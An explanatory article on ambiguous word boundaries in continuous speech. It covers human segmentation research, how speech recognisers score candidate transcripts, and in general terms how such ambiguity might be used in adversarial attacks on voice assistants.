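# Ambiguous word boundaries in continuous speech and their use against speech recognition systems

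## Why spoken words have no clear edges, and what a recogniser does

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) is the conversion of speech into text by a computer, and a recogniser is a system that does this. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) lists transcription among the earliest goals of computer language processing. It identifies the first machine to recognise speech as Radio Rex, a 1920s toy in which a celluloid dog moved when sound energy at 500 Hz released a spring. Rex had only one word to respond to, while a recogniser for ordinary conversation has many thousands, spoken in continuous speech, which flows normally without a pause after each word. To identify the words, the recogniser must also work out where each one ends.

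The same stretch of speech can often be divided into different word sequences, which is called segmentation ambiguity. The stock example is "recognize speech", which sounds much like "wreck a nice beach" when spoken quickly. People usually resolve the ambiguity from context without noticing. A voice assistant, a program that carries out spoken requests on a phone or smart speaker, may act on the wrong division, and anyone who can predict that error may be able to provoke it.

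### Silence is a poor guide

In speech, the end of one word usually blends into the start of the next, without a silence to match the space between written words. "Hit you", for example, often comes out as "hitcha". Pauses do occur, but according to *The Influence of Different Prosodic Cues on Word Segmentation* they are too rare and inconsistent to mark word boundaries in continuous speech, and adults most notice how hard the boundaries are to find when they listen to an unfamiliar language.

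Silences also occur inside words. To say a stop consonant such as /p/, /t/ or /k/, a speaker closes the vocal tract completely for a moment, and the sound stops. A silence alone can make people hear a stop consonant, even when they know it is an illusion. In 1961 Bastian, Eimas and Liberman inserted more than 50 milliseconds of silence between the /s/ and the /l/ in a recording of "slit", and their listeners heard "split". Samuels and Vaux (2020), in *silence-cued stop perception*, repeated the experiment with thirty speakers of American English, using silences of 0 to 160 milliseconds in steps of 8. On average the listeners first reported a stop consonant when the silence reached 45 to 50 milliseconds, depending on the recording. Most of these reports were of "split", but a fair number were of "stlit", which could not be an English word.

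A program that cut recordings at every silence would therefore cut "split" after the /s/ and leave "hitcha" in one piece.

### Same sounds, different words

A phoneme is a unit of sound that distinguishes words in a language. For example, replacing the /p/ in "pin" with /b/ gives "bin". Stanford's *Spoken Language Processing* course defines a phone as any distinct speech sound and an allophone as a variant of a phoneme that does not change the word's meaning.

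Allophones can be the only audible sign of a word boundary. "Night rate" and "nitrate" have the same phonemes in the same order, but in some varieties of English the /t/ of "night rate" becomes a catch in the throat, while the /t/ of "nitrate" runs together with the /r/ into something close to "ch". Linguists use the word juncture for such cues at the transition between two sounds, from which a listener can tell whether a word ends there. Not every speaker produces these cues, and noise can mask them.

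A homophone is a word that sounds like another word with a different spelling or meaning, such as "sail" and "sale". An oronym is a phrase that sounds the same, or nearly the same, as another phrase with different word boundaries, such as "ice cream" and "I scream". (The writer Gyles Brandreth proposed this use of the word in 1980, in a book of word games. Students of place names already used "oronym" for the name of a mountain, and some scholars never accepted the newer sense.)

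Some oronyms are exact, meaning both phrases have the same string of phonemes: "a name" and "an aim", "that stuff" and "that's tough". Others match only roughly. "Wreck a nice beach" lacks the /g/ and the /z/ of "recognize speech" and has a /b/ in place of the /p/. Whether a pair is exact can depend on accent. "Fork handles" and "four candles", from a well-known British comedy sketch, match exactly for a speaker who drops the /h/ of "handles", but only roughly for one who pronounces it. Recordings of the two phrases in an exact oronym may still differ in juncture, so a listener or a machine with good enough sound may have some evidence of which was said.

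When the juncture cues are missing, knowing the vocabulary is not enough to locate the word boundaries. *Active listening* (Friston, Sajid and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with "Grade A" and "grey day". Earlier models of human word recognition assumed that a listener divides speech so that every piece is a known word. That rules out most wrong divisions, but it cannot rule out either of these, since both consist entirely of English words. Friston and colleagues' simulated listener compares the possible divisions and chooses the least surprising one, given the sound and what it expects to come next. Engineers had already arrived at a similar method in a different way.

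### Inside a traditional recogniser

The first recognisers, in the 1950s, handled small sets of separate words such as spoken digits. Bispham (2020), in *The Security of Human-Computer Interaction by Speech*, recounts that work on continuous speech began in the 1960s and that the engineer John Pierce was an early sceptic. Pierce argued that people do not hear each word distinctly but guess what was said from a general sense of what the conversation is about, and that a machine would need a native speaker's knowledge of the language to do the same. Statistics about which words follow which turned out to replace much of that knowledge, and recognisers improved when their designers stopped trying to model the full complexity of human language.

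The design that came out of this work has five parts, and sound passes through them in order.

The recogniser first slices the recording into short overlapping frames, usually a hundredth of a second apart. It then reduces each frame to a short list of numbers, called features, that describe how the sound energy is spread over low and high frequencies. These features don't identify words or mark where they begin and end.

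The acoustic model then scores how well the sound fits a proposed word sequence. For each frame, it estimates how likely each phoneme is to have produced the features. Because people speak at different speeds, the classical acoustic model is a hidden Markov model, a chain of states in which a phoneme can last for few or many frames.

A pronunciation dictionary then connects phonemes to words by listing the phonemes that make up each word in the vocabulary. Word boundaries enter the process at this step, because a string of phonemes has no spaces in it. If two different sequences of dictionary words match the string equally well, the string is ambiguous. The recogniser also can't output a word that the dictionary leaves out. It has to transcribe a missing surname as listed words that sound similar, perhaps as two short ones with a boundary in the middle of the name.

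The language model scores how probable a word sequence is, regardless of the sound. For decades this was an n-gram model, which estimates the probability of a word from the few words before it by counting word sequences in a large body of text. *End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues, 2023) gives the typical length of these sequences as three to five words, including the predicted word. A traditional recogniser uses these probabilities to pick "sale" over "sail" after "for", and they also affect its choice between two ways of dividing the same sound into words.

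Last, the decoder searches for the word sequence with the best combined score from the acoustic and language models. There are too many candidates to try them all, so the decoder drops unpromising ones along the way. It can drop the correct division if the first few words score badly, even if later words would have raised its score.

*No Need for a Lexicon? (2017)* expresses the search as C ∘ L ∘ G. C converts phones labelled with their neighbours into plain phones, L converts sequences of plain phones into words, and G assigns probabilities to word sequences. Engineers train the acoustic, pronunciation and language models separately, and people curate L by hand. If L spells "night rate" and "nitrate" with the same symbols, the recogniser can't use the difference between their /t/ sounds to tell them apart and has to rely on the language model alone. Some designers avoid this problem by using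 separate models for sounds at the edges of words.

### Recognisers that learn from sound to text

Since the 2010s developers have increasingly replaced this chain with a single neural network that learns from recordings paired with their transcripts. Such an "end-to-end" recogniser, as Prabhavalkar and colleagues describe it, needs no phonemes, no pronunciation dictionary and no division between acoustic model and language model. The network turns the frames into an internal representation, from which it produces letters, fragments of words or whole words. One early design, connectionist temporal classification, labels each frame with a letter or a blank. Merging repeated letters and then deleting the blanks leaves the spelling, so ten frames labelled s, blank, blank, e, e, blank, e, e, blank, blank yield "see". When the output consists of letters, a word boundary is marked by a space, and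 the network learns where to put spaces from the same examples it uses to learn spelling. In principle it can pick up juncture cues that a dictionary would discard. It also learns which word sequences are common in its training transcripts and still favours them, but engineers can no longer trace that preference to a particular component.

Recognisers still use separate language models. Prabhavalkar and colleagues note that many studies found an added language model improves accuracy, partly because text is much easier to collect than transcribed speech. Newer systems put a large language model at the output end. In the design that *SpecASR* (2025) describes, an audio encoder compresses the speech and a language model writes the transcript from it piece by piece. *Large Language Model Guided Decoding for Self-Supervised Speech Recognition* (2025) argues that a large language model can use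 more context to interpret ambiguous sound. That should help with most oronyms, but it helps less when the speaker really did say the unlikely phrase, such as "wreck a nice beach".

### From wake word to action

A voice assistant transcribes speech in order to act on it. It starts listening for a command when a user says its wake word, a word or phrase such as "Alexa" on Amazon's assistant. Suppose a user says the wake word and then "show flights from Boston to New York today".

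A detector, usually on the device itself, checks incoming sound for the wake word and little else. When it finds a match, the recogniser transcribes what follows, in many products on the company's servers. The assistant then interprets the transcript. Bispham describes a widely used scheme in which software identifies a general domain (travel), then an intent (find a flight), and then fills slots such as the city of departure. One way to fill slots is to tag every word as the beginning of a slot, inside one, or outside all of them, which keeps "New York" together as one destination. Finally, a dialogue manager selects an action, such as reading out some flights. If the user asks for a skill, a voice app that often comes from a third party, the assistant must also pick out its invocation name, the name a user says to open it.

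A boundary error can enter this sequence at more than one point. The wake-word detector may match a stretch of conversation that spans two or more words. The recogniser may divide the command in the wrong places. During interpretation, the assistant may wrongly identify where a skill's name ends and the rest of the sentence begins, even if the transcript is correct. This last error concerns the boundary of a name rather than a word, and it can occur without any ambiguous sound.

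Many voice assistant failures do not involve boundaries of either sort. Bispham mentions users who asked Apple's Siri to charge their phone, and Siri dialled the emergency services. She classes this as a failure of understanding, not transcription.

An adversarial input is designed to make a system produce an output that its user did not intend. It doesn't have to exploit a recognition error. In 2017, a Burger King television advertisement included a spoken command for Google's assistant that viewers could hear clearly, and their devices responded. Bispham is more concerned about sound that the assistant treats as a command but people hear as something different or meaningless, because the owner then has no reason to be alarmed. Ambiguous word boundaries are one possible source of such sound.

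An attacker's method depends on their access to the system. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only observe the system's outputs, for instance by playing hundreds of phrases to a smart speaker and noting what it does. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the system's internals. With a copy of the neural network, they can calculate which small changes to a recording will push the transcript towards a chosen sentence. Outsiders generally don't have a copy of a commercial assistant's network, so attacks on those products tend to be black-box.

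### Boundary, homophone and sound errors

Descriptions of misheard speech often conflate three distinct effects. We can distinguish them by writing the speaker's words and the misheard version as strings of phonemes without spaces, then comparing the strings and where the words divide.

| Spoken | Transcribed | Phonemes | Word boundaries | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a name" | "an aim" | same | moved | changed boundary |
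| "sail" | "sale" | same | same | swapped homophone |
| "pin" | "bin" | /p/ becomes /b/ | same | substituted sound |
| "recognize speech" | "wreck a nice beach" | /g/ and /z/ lost, /p/ becomes /b/ | moved | boundary and sounds together |

Better microphones and quieter rooms help a recogniser tell "pin" from "bin", which sound different, but not "sail" from "sale", which only context can distinguish. Phrases that differ only in where a word boundary falls are an intermediate case, because the recording may or may not preserve the juncture cues that separate them.

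Standard accuracy figures do not separate boundary errors from other errors. Researchers usually report word error rate, which is the number of words a recogniser has replaced, dropped or inserted, divided by the number of words spoken. "Sale" for "sail" counts as one error, and so does "bin" for "pin". "Wreck a nice beach" for "recognize speech" counts as four errors against two spoken words, a rate of 200 per cent. Bispham reports that in 2016 a Microsoft system matched professional transcribers on recorded conversations, with a word error rate of 5.9 per cent. That figure does not show how many of the remaining errors involved boundaries.

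Mixed cases, like the last row of the table, are hard to judge. The moved boundary may have caused the error, or it may have resulted from a misheard consonant that made a different set of words the best fit. To find out, an experimenter would have to keep the phonemes fixed and vary only the juncture, or keep the boundary fixed and vary the sounds. Without such a comparison, a transcript with misplaced word boundaries doesn't show how much the boundaries contributed to the error.

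## How people mishear word boundaries

An attacker who uses ambiguous word boundaries to hide a voice command has to predict how both people and the recogniser will divide the sound. Psychologists have studied the human side in detail by collecting mishearings in which listeners misplaced a word boundary and by running experiments that change one cue at a time.

English listeners find word boundaries using the words they know and what the speaker is likely to mean. They can also use cues in the sound, such as which syllables are stressed, how long the vowels and consonants last, whether a consonant is followed by a puff of air (aspiration), and whether English allows two neighbouring sounds within one word. No cue marks every boundary, and two cues can suggest different boundaries.

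### Words inside other words

The phrase "we stop begging" also contains "east", "top" and "egg". Cutler, Demuth and McQueen (2002) use it to explain why listeners rarely notice these extra words. Every word that matches part of the sound becomes active in the listener's mind and competes with the others. "We stop begging" wins because it accounts for all of the sound. "East" leaves a /w/ before it, "top" leaves "weace" and "egg" leaves a /b/. Since none of these leftovers is a word, the extra words get no support from adjacent words.

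Embedded words are common in ordinary speech. In *Words within words in a real-speech corpus*, Cutler, McQueen and colleagues (1994) searched 50,000 words of spoken British English and found that embedded words most often come at the start of the longer word, as "cap" does in "captain". This position is awkward for listeners because they hear all of "cap" before the rest of "captain".

Norris, McQueen and Cutler (1995), in *Competition and Segmentation in Spoken-Word Recognition*, give two reasons to doubt that listeners work from left to right, recognising each word and starting the next where it ends. For more than a third of words, listeners cannot reliably identify the word until after it has finished. And a listener who missed one word could not resume recognising words until the next clearly marked boundary.

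McQueen, Norris and Cutler (1994) tested the competition account in *Competition in spoken word recognition*. Listeners heard two-syllable nonsense strings and had to spot any real word inside them. "Mess" was harder to find in "duh-MESS", which is the start of "domestic", than in "nuh-MESS", which begins no English word. "Domestic" starts a syllable earlier than "mess", so words can compete even when they begin at different points.

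The effect was weaker with "sack". Listeners found "sack" harder to spot in "SACK-ruhf", the start of "sacrifice", than in "SACK-ruhk", but only when they had to take in the whole string. Norris and colleagues point out that the two strings are identical up to their last consonant, so a quick listener answers before they differ.

The 1994 experiments came with a computer model, Shortlist, which gathers the words that roughly fit the sound and lets overlapping candidates suppress one another. Like a recogniser's decoder, it compares whole words instead of finding the boundaries first. The model reproduced the competition effects, but it could not explain why listeners found words more easily in strings like "nuh-MESS" than in ones like "SACK-ruhk", so its designers turned to stress to explain the difference.

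### The stress rule

A strong syllable has a full vowel, while a weak one has a reduced vowel, usually the "uh" at the start of "about". *The role of strong syllables in segmentation for lexical access* (Cutler and Norris, 1988) proposed that English listeners start a new word whenever they hear a strong syllable. This is the metrical segmentation strategy, or stress rule.

English listeners who assume that a strong syllable starts a new word will usually be right. According to figures that Norris and colleagues cite, more than 90 per cent of content words (nouns, verbs and other words with a meaning of their own) in typical speech begin with a strong syllable, and about three quarters of strong syllables begin a content word. Kuijk (1996) reports that 69 per cent of weak syllables begin grammatical words such as "the" or "of", 26 per cent fall inside or at the end of a word, and only 5 per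 cent begin a content word.

In Cutler and Norris's experiment, listeners took longer to spot "mint" in "mintayve" than in "mintesh". The second syllable of "mintayve" is strong, so on their account listeners start a new word at the /t/, which splits "mint". Norris and colleagues repeated the test and found the effect was clearest when many English words began with the same sounds as the second syllable. Stress seems to favour some candidate words over others as they compete for recognition, and it matters more when there are more candidates.

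Mishearings are a more natural test. If people follow the rule, they should often insert a false boundary before a strong syllable and often miss a real one before a weak syllable. They should rarely insert a false boundary before a weak syllable or miss a real one before a strong syllable. In *Segmentation Errors by Human Listeners*, Butterfield and Cutler (1988) counted all four kinds of error, first in everyday mishearings and then in an experiment with very quiet speech.

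| Error | Example | Does the rule predict it? | Everyday mishearings | Faint speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False boundary before a strong syllable | "reverse" → "your purse" | yes | 41 | 144 |
| Missed boundary before a weak syllable | "she'll officially" → "Sheila Fishley" | yes | 54 | 52 |
| False boundary before a weak syllable | "effective" → "effect of" | no | 21 | 48 |
| Missed boundary before a strong syllable | "any clips" → "an eclipse" | no | 23 | 13 |

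The everyday examples came from published collections and from Cutler's own notes over several years. They contained 111 mishearings with 139 misplaced boundaries, 95 of which matched the rule's prediction. Few collectors had written down the surrounding conversation, so the researchers could not count the opportunities for each kind of error or test the difference statistically.

To solve that problem, the researchers played 18 people 48 unpredictable six-syllable phrases, such as "rings amused the sultan", in which strong and weak syllables alternated. They set the volume for each person so that he or she could repeat only about half of a set of test words. Of 864 responses, 414 had the right number of syllables, and 168 of those had at least one boundary in the wrong place. The rule predicted 196 of the 257 boundary errors, far more than expected by chance given the opportunities for each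 kind of error. The words listeners reported were no more frequent overall than the ones in the recording, so listeners were not just substituting more common words.

The rule holds much better for strong syllables than for weak ones. In faint speech, listeners inserted a boundary before a strong syllable 144 times and missed one only 13 times, but for weak syllables the two errors were almost equally common. *Rhythmic cues to speech segmentation* (Cutler and Butterfield, 1992), the journal version of the work, accounts for many of the exceptions. When listeners inserted a false boundary before a strong syllable, they tended to hear a content word after it, whereas before a weak syllable they tended to hear a grammatical word. For instance, one listener heard "dusty senseless drilling" as "thus he sent his drill in", with false boundaries before three weak syllables, which became "he", "his"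 and "in".

Another response from the same experiment shows the rule step by step. The phrase was "achieve her ways instead", or, with the strong syllables in capitals, "a-CHIEVE her WAYS in-STEAD". Someone who began a new word at every strong syllable would divide it like this:

a | CHIEVE her | WAYS in | STEAD

The rule therefore predicts that the listener will insert false boundaries in the middle of "achieve" and "instead", and miss the real boundaries before "her" and "instead", which both begin with weak syllables. The listener wrote "a cheaper way to stay", which contains both false boundaries, before "cheaper" and before "stay". The listener also missed the boundary before "her", which became the end of "cheaper", but kept the one before "instead" because they heard its weak first syllable as a grammatical word, "to".

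"Wreck a nice beach" also fits the pattern. The last syllable of "recognize" is strong and becomes the separate word "nice", while the weak syllable before it becomes "a".

Both examples involve misheard sounds as well as misplaced boundaries. "A cheaper" has a /p/ where "achieve her" has a /v/, and the speech was so quiet that the consonants were as uncertain as the boundaries. Butterfield and Cutler also left out errors in which only a consonant or two moved across a word boundary, such as "a nice bucket" for "an ice bucket", so their counts don't cover exact oronyms such as "a name" and "an aim". Stress helps listeners little with these because the same syllable is strong in both phrases.

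One later experiment did not find a benefit that the rule seems to imply. In *Metrical structure and the perception of time-compressed speech*, Young, Altmann and colleagues (1993) speeded up recordings to make them hard to follow. Sentences whose content words all began with strong syllables were not significantly easier to understand than sentences whose content words all began with weak ones.

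### Length, aspiration and sound sequences

When stress doesn't distinguish two phrases, juncture cues sometimes do. In "that's tough", the /t/ that starts "tough" is followed by a puff of air. In "that stuff", the /t/ follows an /s/ in the same word, where English speakers produce little or no puff. Syllable length is another clue. Gow and Gordon (1993), in *The distinctiveness of word onsets*, recorded three speakers reading pairs such as "cartel" and "car tell", in isolation and in sentences at slow and fast speeds. Syllables at the start of a word were longer than matching syllables later in a word, and their vowels were less reduced.

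*Lexical and Prelexical Influences on Word Segmentation* (Gow and Gordon, 1995) tested whether listeners use such differences by playing them oronyms such as "two lips" and "tulips". The method, cross-modal priming, works because people recognise a written word faster just after hearing a related word. Listeners heard one of the phrases in a sentence, and as the phrase ended they saw a string of letters and decided whether it was a word. "Two lips" sped up responses to words related to either "lips" or "tulips", while "tulips" sped up only responses to words related to the flower. Pronouncing "lips" as a separate word was enough to bring it to mind but did not rule out "tulips", so a listener who ends up hearing the right phrase may have briefly considered the wrong one.

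Length also helps listeners distinguish embedded words from the longer words that contain them. The syllable "cat" tends to have a different duration as a whole word than as the start of "catalog", and experiments in *Ambiguity and Competition in Lexical Segmentation* showed that listeners use this difference. In *Leading up the Lexical Garden-Path*, Davis, Marslen-Wilson and Gaskell made the task harder with phrases like "cap tucked", where the "t" still fits "captain". They compared these with phrases like "cap looking", where the "l" does not fit.

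Some sequences of sounds strongly indicate whether a word boundary is present. White, Mattys and Wiget (2012), in *Segmentation cues in conversational speech*, counted sound pairs in a collection of American conversations. The pair /mr/, as in "cream rickshaw", occurred 108 times across a word boundary and never inside a word, while /br/ occurred only 4 times across a boundary and 455 times inside words. A language also limits what can be a word. Cutler and colleagues note that listeners often fail to spot "egg" in "fegg" because that division would leave an /f/ on its own.

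### A Japanese comparison

The stress rule does not help in a language that does not alternate strong and weak syllables. Norris and colleagues cite evidence that French listeners divide speech by syllables and Japanese listeners by moras. A mora is a unit of timing. It is often a vowel with or without a consonant before it, but an /n/ at the end of a syllable also counts as one. "Honda" therefore has two syllables and three moras: ho-n-da.

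An experiment described in the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' list of James McQueen's papers tested this rhythm against the limits on possible words. Japanese listeners had trouble finding a word when only a single consonant was left over, much as English listeners have trouble finding "egg" in "fegg". A nasal that formed its own mora did not cause this trouble, even though it cannot be a Japanese word either. Listeners apparently took the edge of the mora as a sign that a word might begin or end there. People with different native languages may therefore hear word boundaries in different places in the same recording.

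### Which cue wins

Mattys, White and Melhorn (2005), in *Integration of multiple speech segmentation cues*, made cues to word boundaries conflict to see which ones listeners would follow. Listeners relied most on their knowledge of words and context, then on details of the sounds, including permitted sequences, length, and the way neighbouring sounds blend together, and least on stress. They used the lower-ranked cues instead when the researchers removed the context or the recognisable words, or added white noise.

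Mattys (2003) had already found the same reversal in *Stress-based speech segmentation revisited*. When stress conflicted with sound sequences or blending, it had no detectable effect on how listeners divided clear speech. With background noise, strong syllables produced more priming than weak ones, whatever the other cues indicated. *Stress versus coarticulation*, also by Mattys, reports five further experiments in which the stress pattern of a spoken fragment made no difference, but blending between the fragment and the preceding speech did.

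These results can be reconciled with the stress rule, because Butterfield and Cutler's listeners heard speech at the edge of audibility, where Mattys would also expect stress to matter. Together, the two lines of work suggest that English listeners fall back on stress when they can't make out much else. Attacks that distort a command or bury it in noise therefore change which cues people rely on as well as how much they can hear. A nonsense command lacks the known words that listeners usually use to work out where words begin and end.

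Knowing more words does not seem to change how much listeners fall back on the stress rule. *Does Vocabulary Knowledge Affect Lexical Segmentation in Adverse Conditions?* (Bishell, 2015) analysed the errors of 34 young adults who listened to speech in noise. Those with larger vocabularies recognised more of the words, but they made no fewer boundary errors and followed the stress rule to a similar degree.

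The rhythm and pitch of earlier syllables can also change where people hear a word boundary. Dilley, Mattys and Vinke (2010) used sequences that could end in "crisis turnip" or "cry sister nip". They changed the pitch and timing of the earlier syllables but not the last few, and this shifted which words people heard at the end. Because the sounds at the disputed boundary stayed the same, this is much clearer evidence of a boundary effect than a mishearing in which consonants also change.

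### Laboratory phrases and conversation

Experimenters choose phrases for their ambiguity and often present them with little or no context. An attacker can also choose ambiguous phrases but usually can't control the surrounding conversation, which normally leaves only one sensible way to divide the speech into words. A listener can use the meaning of "I planted some tulips" to find the word boundaries, but "Rings amused the sultan" provides almost no such help.

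White and colleagues checked whether findings from careful laboratory speech hold for conversation. Pairs of speakers guided each other around maps with odd landmarks, and at least a month later they read their own sentences aloud from a list. The landmark names were paired to differ either in how common the phrase was ("oil tanker" and the less common "seal tanker") or in whether a sound sequence suggested a word boundary (as in "cream rickshaw" but not "drab rickshaw"). The researchers then played the names to 224 British listeners, who saw a string of letters after each one and decided whether it was a word.

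People recognised "tanker" faster after "oil tanker" than after "seal tanker", whether the recording came from conversation or reading. The sound sequences made no measurable difference, even with 117 listeners in that part of the analysis. Earlier studies found an effect, but White and colleagues note that those studies put nonsense next to the target word or cut off the context. When listeners can find a real word on each side of the boundary, they seem to have little need for the sound sequence.

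In conversation, speakers made the first consonant of the second word slightly longer in the unlikely phrases (85 milliseconds on average) than in the likely ones (78 milliseconds), perhaps to mark the less predictable boundary more clearly. Judging by their response times, listeners did not appear to use the difference.

The study supports the top of the ranking, but it does not show how often context helps listeners divide a true oronym correctly, because "seal tanker", though an odd phrase, has only one reasonable division. White and colleagues also acknowledge that "oil" may have brought "tanker" to mind by association, in which case part of the advantage did not come from finding the boundary.

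Nobody knows how often people misplace word boundaries in daily life. Butterfield and Cutler describe slips of the ear as infrequent and hard to collect. Collections of these slips include only the ones somebody noticed, and they do not count the phrases people heard correctly.

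## "Recognize speech" or "wreck a nice beach": how a recogniser chooses

A person who misses a word boundary can often recover by thinking about what the speaker probably meant. A recogniser does something comparable by calculating a score for each candidate transcript and outputting the highest-scoring one. For "recognize speech" and "wreck a nice beach", the calculation is short enough to do by hand.

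### The two phrases, sound by sound

The table lines up the phonemes of the two phrases. The symbol ə stands for the "uh" at the start of "about", aɪ for the vowel of "nice", iː for the vowel of "beach" and tʃ for "ch".

| Phrase | | | | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "recognize speech" | r | e | k | ə | g | n | aɪ | z | s | p | iː | tʃ |
| "wreck a nice beach" | r | e | k | ə | – | n | aɪ | – | s | b | iː | tʃ |

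Nine of the twelve phonemes in "recognize speech" exactly match phonemes in "wreck a nice beach", which makes the two phrases near oronyms. Fast speech makes the three differences even smaller.

Some speakers drop the /g/ in "recognize". Readers of the linguist Mark Liberman's 2014 Language Log post, *Wrecking a nice beach*, disagreed about how many. One British reader said he always pronounces it and that the pun doesn't work for him. Another British reader said he drops it in fast speech, and cited the *Longman Pronunciation Dictionary* as giving both forms.

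"Recognize speech" has a /z/ followed by an /s/ where its two words meet, while "wreck a nice beach" has only the /s/ of "nice" at that point. The only difference between the two sounds is that the vocal cords vibrate for /z/. This vibration tends to fade next to an /s/, leaving one longish hiss that could pass for the end of "nice".

The change from /p/ to /b/ is partly a result of moving the word boundary. The /p/ in "speech", like the /t/ in "stuff", follows an /s/ and has little or no puff of air. A listener who starts a new word after the /s/ hears a consonant without a puff at the start of that word and takes it for /b/. A listener who starts the word before the /s/ has to hear the same consonant as /p/, because English words do not begin with /sb/. One Language Log reader noticed that "wreck a nice peach" is a worse pun than "wreck a nice beach", even though its phonemes are closer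 to the original.

*Application of Fuzzy Mathematics to Speech-to-Text Conversion by Elimination of Paralinguistic Content* (2012) lists a third candidate, "wreck an ice beach", beside "recognize speech" and "wreck a nice beach" in a short account of word boundary ambiguity. "Wreck an ice beach" has the same ten phonemes as "wreck a nice beach" in the same order, so the two phrases are an exact oronym and differ only in whether the /n/ ends the second word or begins the third.

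### Where the example came from

The example probably began with people listening to a machine, although it usually illustrates a computer's mistake. Mark Liberman traces it to his former colleague Manfred Schroeder, who worked at Bell Labs on vocoders, devices that reduce speech to a compact signal and rebuild it at the other end. Schroeder noticed that "how to recognize speech" came out of his machine sounding like "how to wreck a nice beach", according to a passage Liberman quotes from Dave Tompkins's history of the vocoder, *How to Wreck a Nice Beach* (2010).

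Liberman thinks the beach in the phrase came from Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's novel *The First Circle*, in which prisoners work on speech encoding in a Soviet laboratory. Solzhenitsyn compares their task to taking a seaside resort apart, packing it into matchboxes and reassembling it somewhere else. Liberman first heard the phrase in 1975 or 1976 from Schroeder, who connected it with the book. He is "fairly certain" that Schroeder invented the phrase.

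The earliest printed use of the phrase that turned up in the discussion is in a 1973 conference paper by N. Rex Dixon, as part of a serious argument. Dixon considered a recogniser that would scan continuous speech for long, common words such as "relationship" and "recognize", on the theory that short words would rarely combine to produce the same sounds. With a large enough vocabulary they do, as when "real Asian ship" sounds like "relationship" and "wreck a nice" sounds like "recognize". The rest of the sentence does not always show which was meant. "He can always recognize speech whenever it is necessary" is still a sentence when "wreck a nice beach" replaces "recognize speech".

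By the 1980s speech engineers were using the phrase routinely. Apple put it on a T-shirt for volunteers who read phrases into a microphone, according to one recipient's column, *Excuse me, what was that?* (1998).

### The decoder's rule

The aim is to find the word sequence W that is most probable given the sound X, written P(W|X). Traditional recognisers cannot estimate this directly, so they use Bayes' rule to turn it round:

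P(W|X) = P(X|W) × P(W) / P(X)

P(X), the probability of the sound itself, is the same for every candidate, so the decoder compares candidates using only the product of the other two terms. A 2015 tutorial at IJCAI, an artificial intelligence conference, gives this product as the basis of most systems that turn a signal into text, including handwriting recognition and spelling correction.

Products of many small probabilities are awkward to compute, so engineers take logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. They also add two adjustable numbers, and the decoder then looks for the W that maximises:

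log P(X|W) + λ log P(W) + β|W|

- log P(X|W) is the acoustic score, which the acoustic model supplies.
- log P(W) is the language score, which the language model supplies.
- λ (lambda) is the weight of the language score relative to the acoustic score.
- |W| is the number of words in the candidate, and β (beta) is a bonus for each word. A negative β would be a penalty.

Logarithms of probabilities are negative, and a score closer to zero is better. The scores in the next table are invented for illustration.

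| Candidate | Acoustic | Language | Words | Total at λ = 1, β = 0 | Total at λ = 0.2, β = 0 | Total at λ = 1, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "recognize speech" | −120 | −9 | 2 | −129 | −121.8 | −123 |
| "wreck a nice beach" | −118 | −16 | 4 | −134 | −121.2 | −122 |
| "wreck an ice beach" | −118 | −20 | 4 | −138 | −122 | −126 |

In this example the speaker has mumbled, and the sound fits "wreck a nice beach" slightly better. The scores are natural logarithms, so the acoustic gap of 2 means the sound is about seven times as probable under that phrase as under "recognize speech". The language gap of 7 favours "recognize speech", which is about 1,100 times as probable in English as "wreck a nice beach". Adding the two scores at full weight puts "recognize speech" ahead by 5.

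For the same recording, lowering λ to 0.2 shrinks the language gap from 7 to 1.4, which is less than the acoustic gap, so "wreck a nice beach" wins. The two phrases tie when λ is 2/7, or about 0.29. The word bonus, β, can also change the result. "Wreck a nice beach" has two more words than "recognize speech", so each unit of β closes the gap by 2, and at λ = 1 the longer phrase wins once β exceeds 2.5.

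The third candidate is different because "a nice" and "an ice" get exactly the same acoustic score if the pronunciation dictionary ignores juncture. They also have the same number of words, so β cancels out. The language model alone decides between them, and any positive λ gives the same winner. Such a recogniser would transcribe "an ice beach" wrongly every time, however the engineers set λ and β. They could fix this only by making the acoustic model detect juncture or by getting the language model to give "an ice beach" the higher probability. When the two readings of an exact oronym differ in word count, as with "nitrate" and "night rate", β can also affect the choice.

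### Why engineers adjust the weights

Bayes' rule does not include λ or β. Engineers add λ because the two scores are not really on the same scale. A classical acoustic model treats each hundredth of a second as separate evidence, although neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so it counts much of the evidence many times. Traditional recognisers often compensate with a λ well above 1.

The bonus β offsets a language model's bias against candidates with more words. The model multiplies in a probability for each word, so longer candidates generally get lower scores. This applies to models based on the frequencies of short word sequences, which Singh, Lambert and Raj (2010) describe as part of every modern large-vocabulary recogniser of their time. The invented score of −16 might consist of −8 for "wreck", −2 for "a", −2.5 for "nice" and −3.5 for "beach", while "recognize speech" has only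 two such terms. Raising λ increases the disadvantage of longer candidates. The recogniser would tend to merge short words into long ones without a bonus, and to break long words up if the bonus were too large.

Engineers usually choose λ and β by trying different values on a set of transcribed recordings and keeping the ones with the lowest word error rate. These values suit the average recording but may still be wrong for a particular oronym. A strong preference for probable wording also weakens security, because it can lead the recogniser to transcribe a sound that fits no sentence well as a likely command.

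The probability a language model assigns to a phrase depends on how much of the conversation it takes into account. Mark Liberman wrote his post after a friend, Bob Ladd, sent him a story about a beach in Sardinia. The authorities had paved the road, added a sidewalk and put up no-parking signs. This caused a traffic jam, and Ladd concluded that they had managed to "wreck a nice beach". Anybody who had followed the story would find those words reasonable. A model that uses only the previous three or four words would have little of that context, and would still give "recognize speech" a higher probability.

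Even with perfect probabilities, the rule has a less obvious weakness. Stolcke, Konig and Weintraub (1997), in *Explicit Word Error Minimization in N-best List Rescoring*, showed that picking the most probable sentence does not give the lowest word error rate, especially when errors are common. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a recogniser assigns these probabilities after hearing a recording:

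| Candidate | Probability | Expected word errors if chosen |
|---|---|---|
| "wreck a nice beach" | 40% | 2.4 |
| "recognize speech" | 35% | 1.85 |
| "recognized speech" | 25% | 1.95 |

The usual rule picks "wreck a nice beach", but there is a 60 per cent chance that the speaker said one of the other two phrases, in which case all four words would be wrong. "Recognize speech" is less probable, but if the speaker said "recognized speech", it has only one error. Candidates with the same word boundaries also share most of their words, so the probability of each lowers the expected number of word errors in the others. Stolcke and colleagues developed an algorithm that finds the candidate with the fewest expected word errors in a list.

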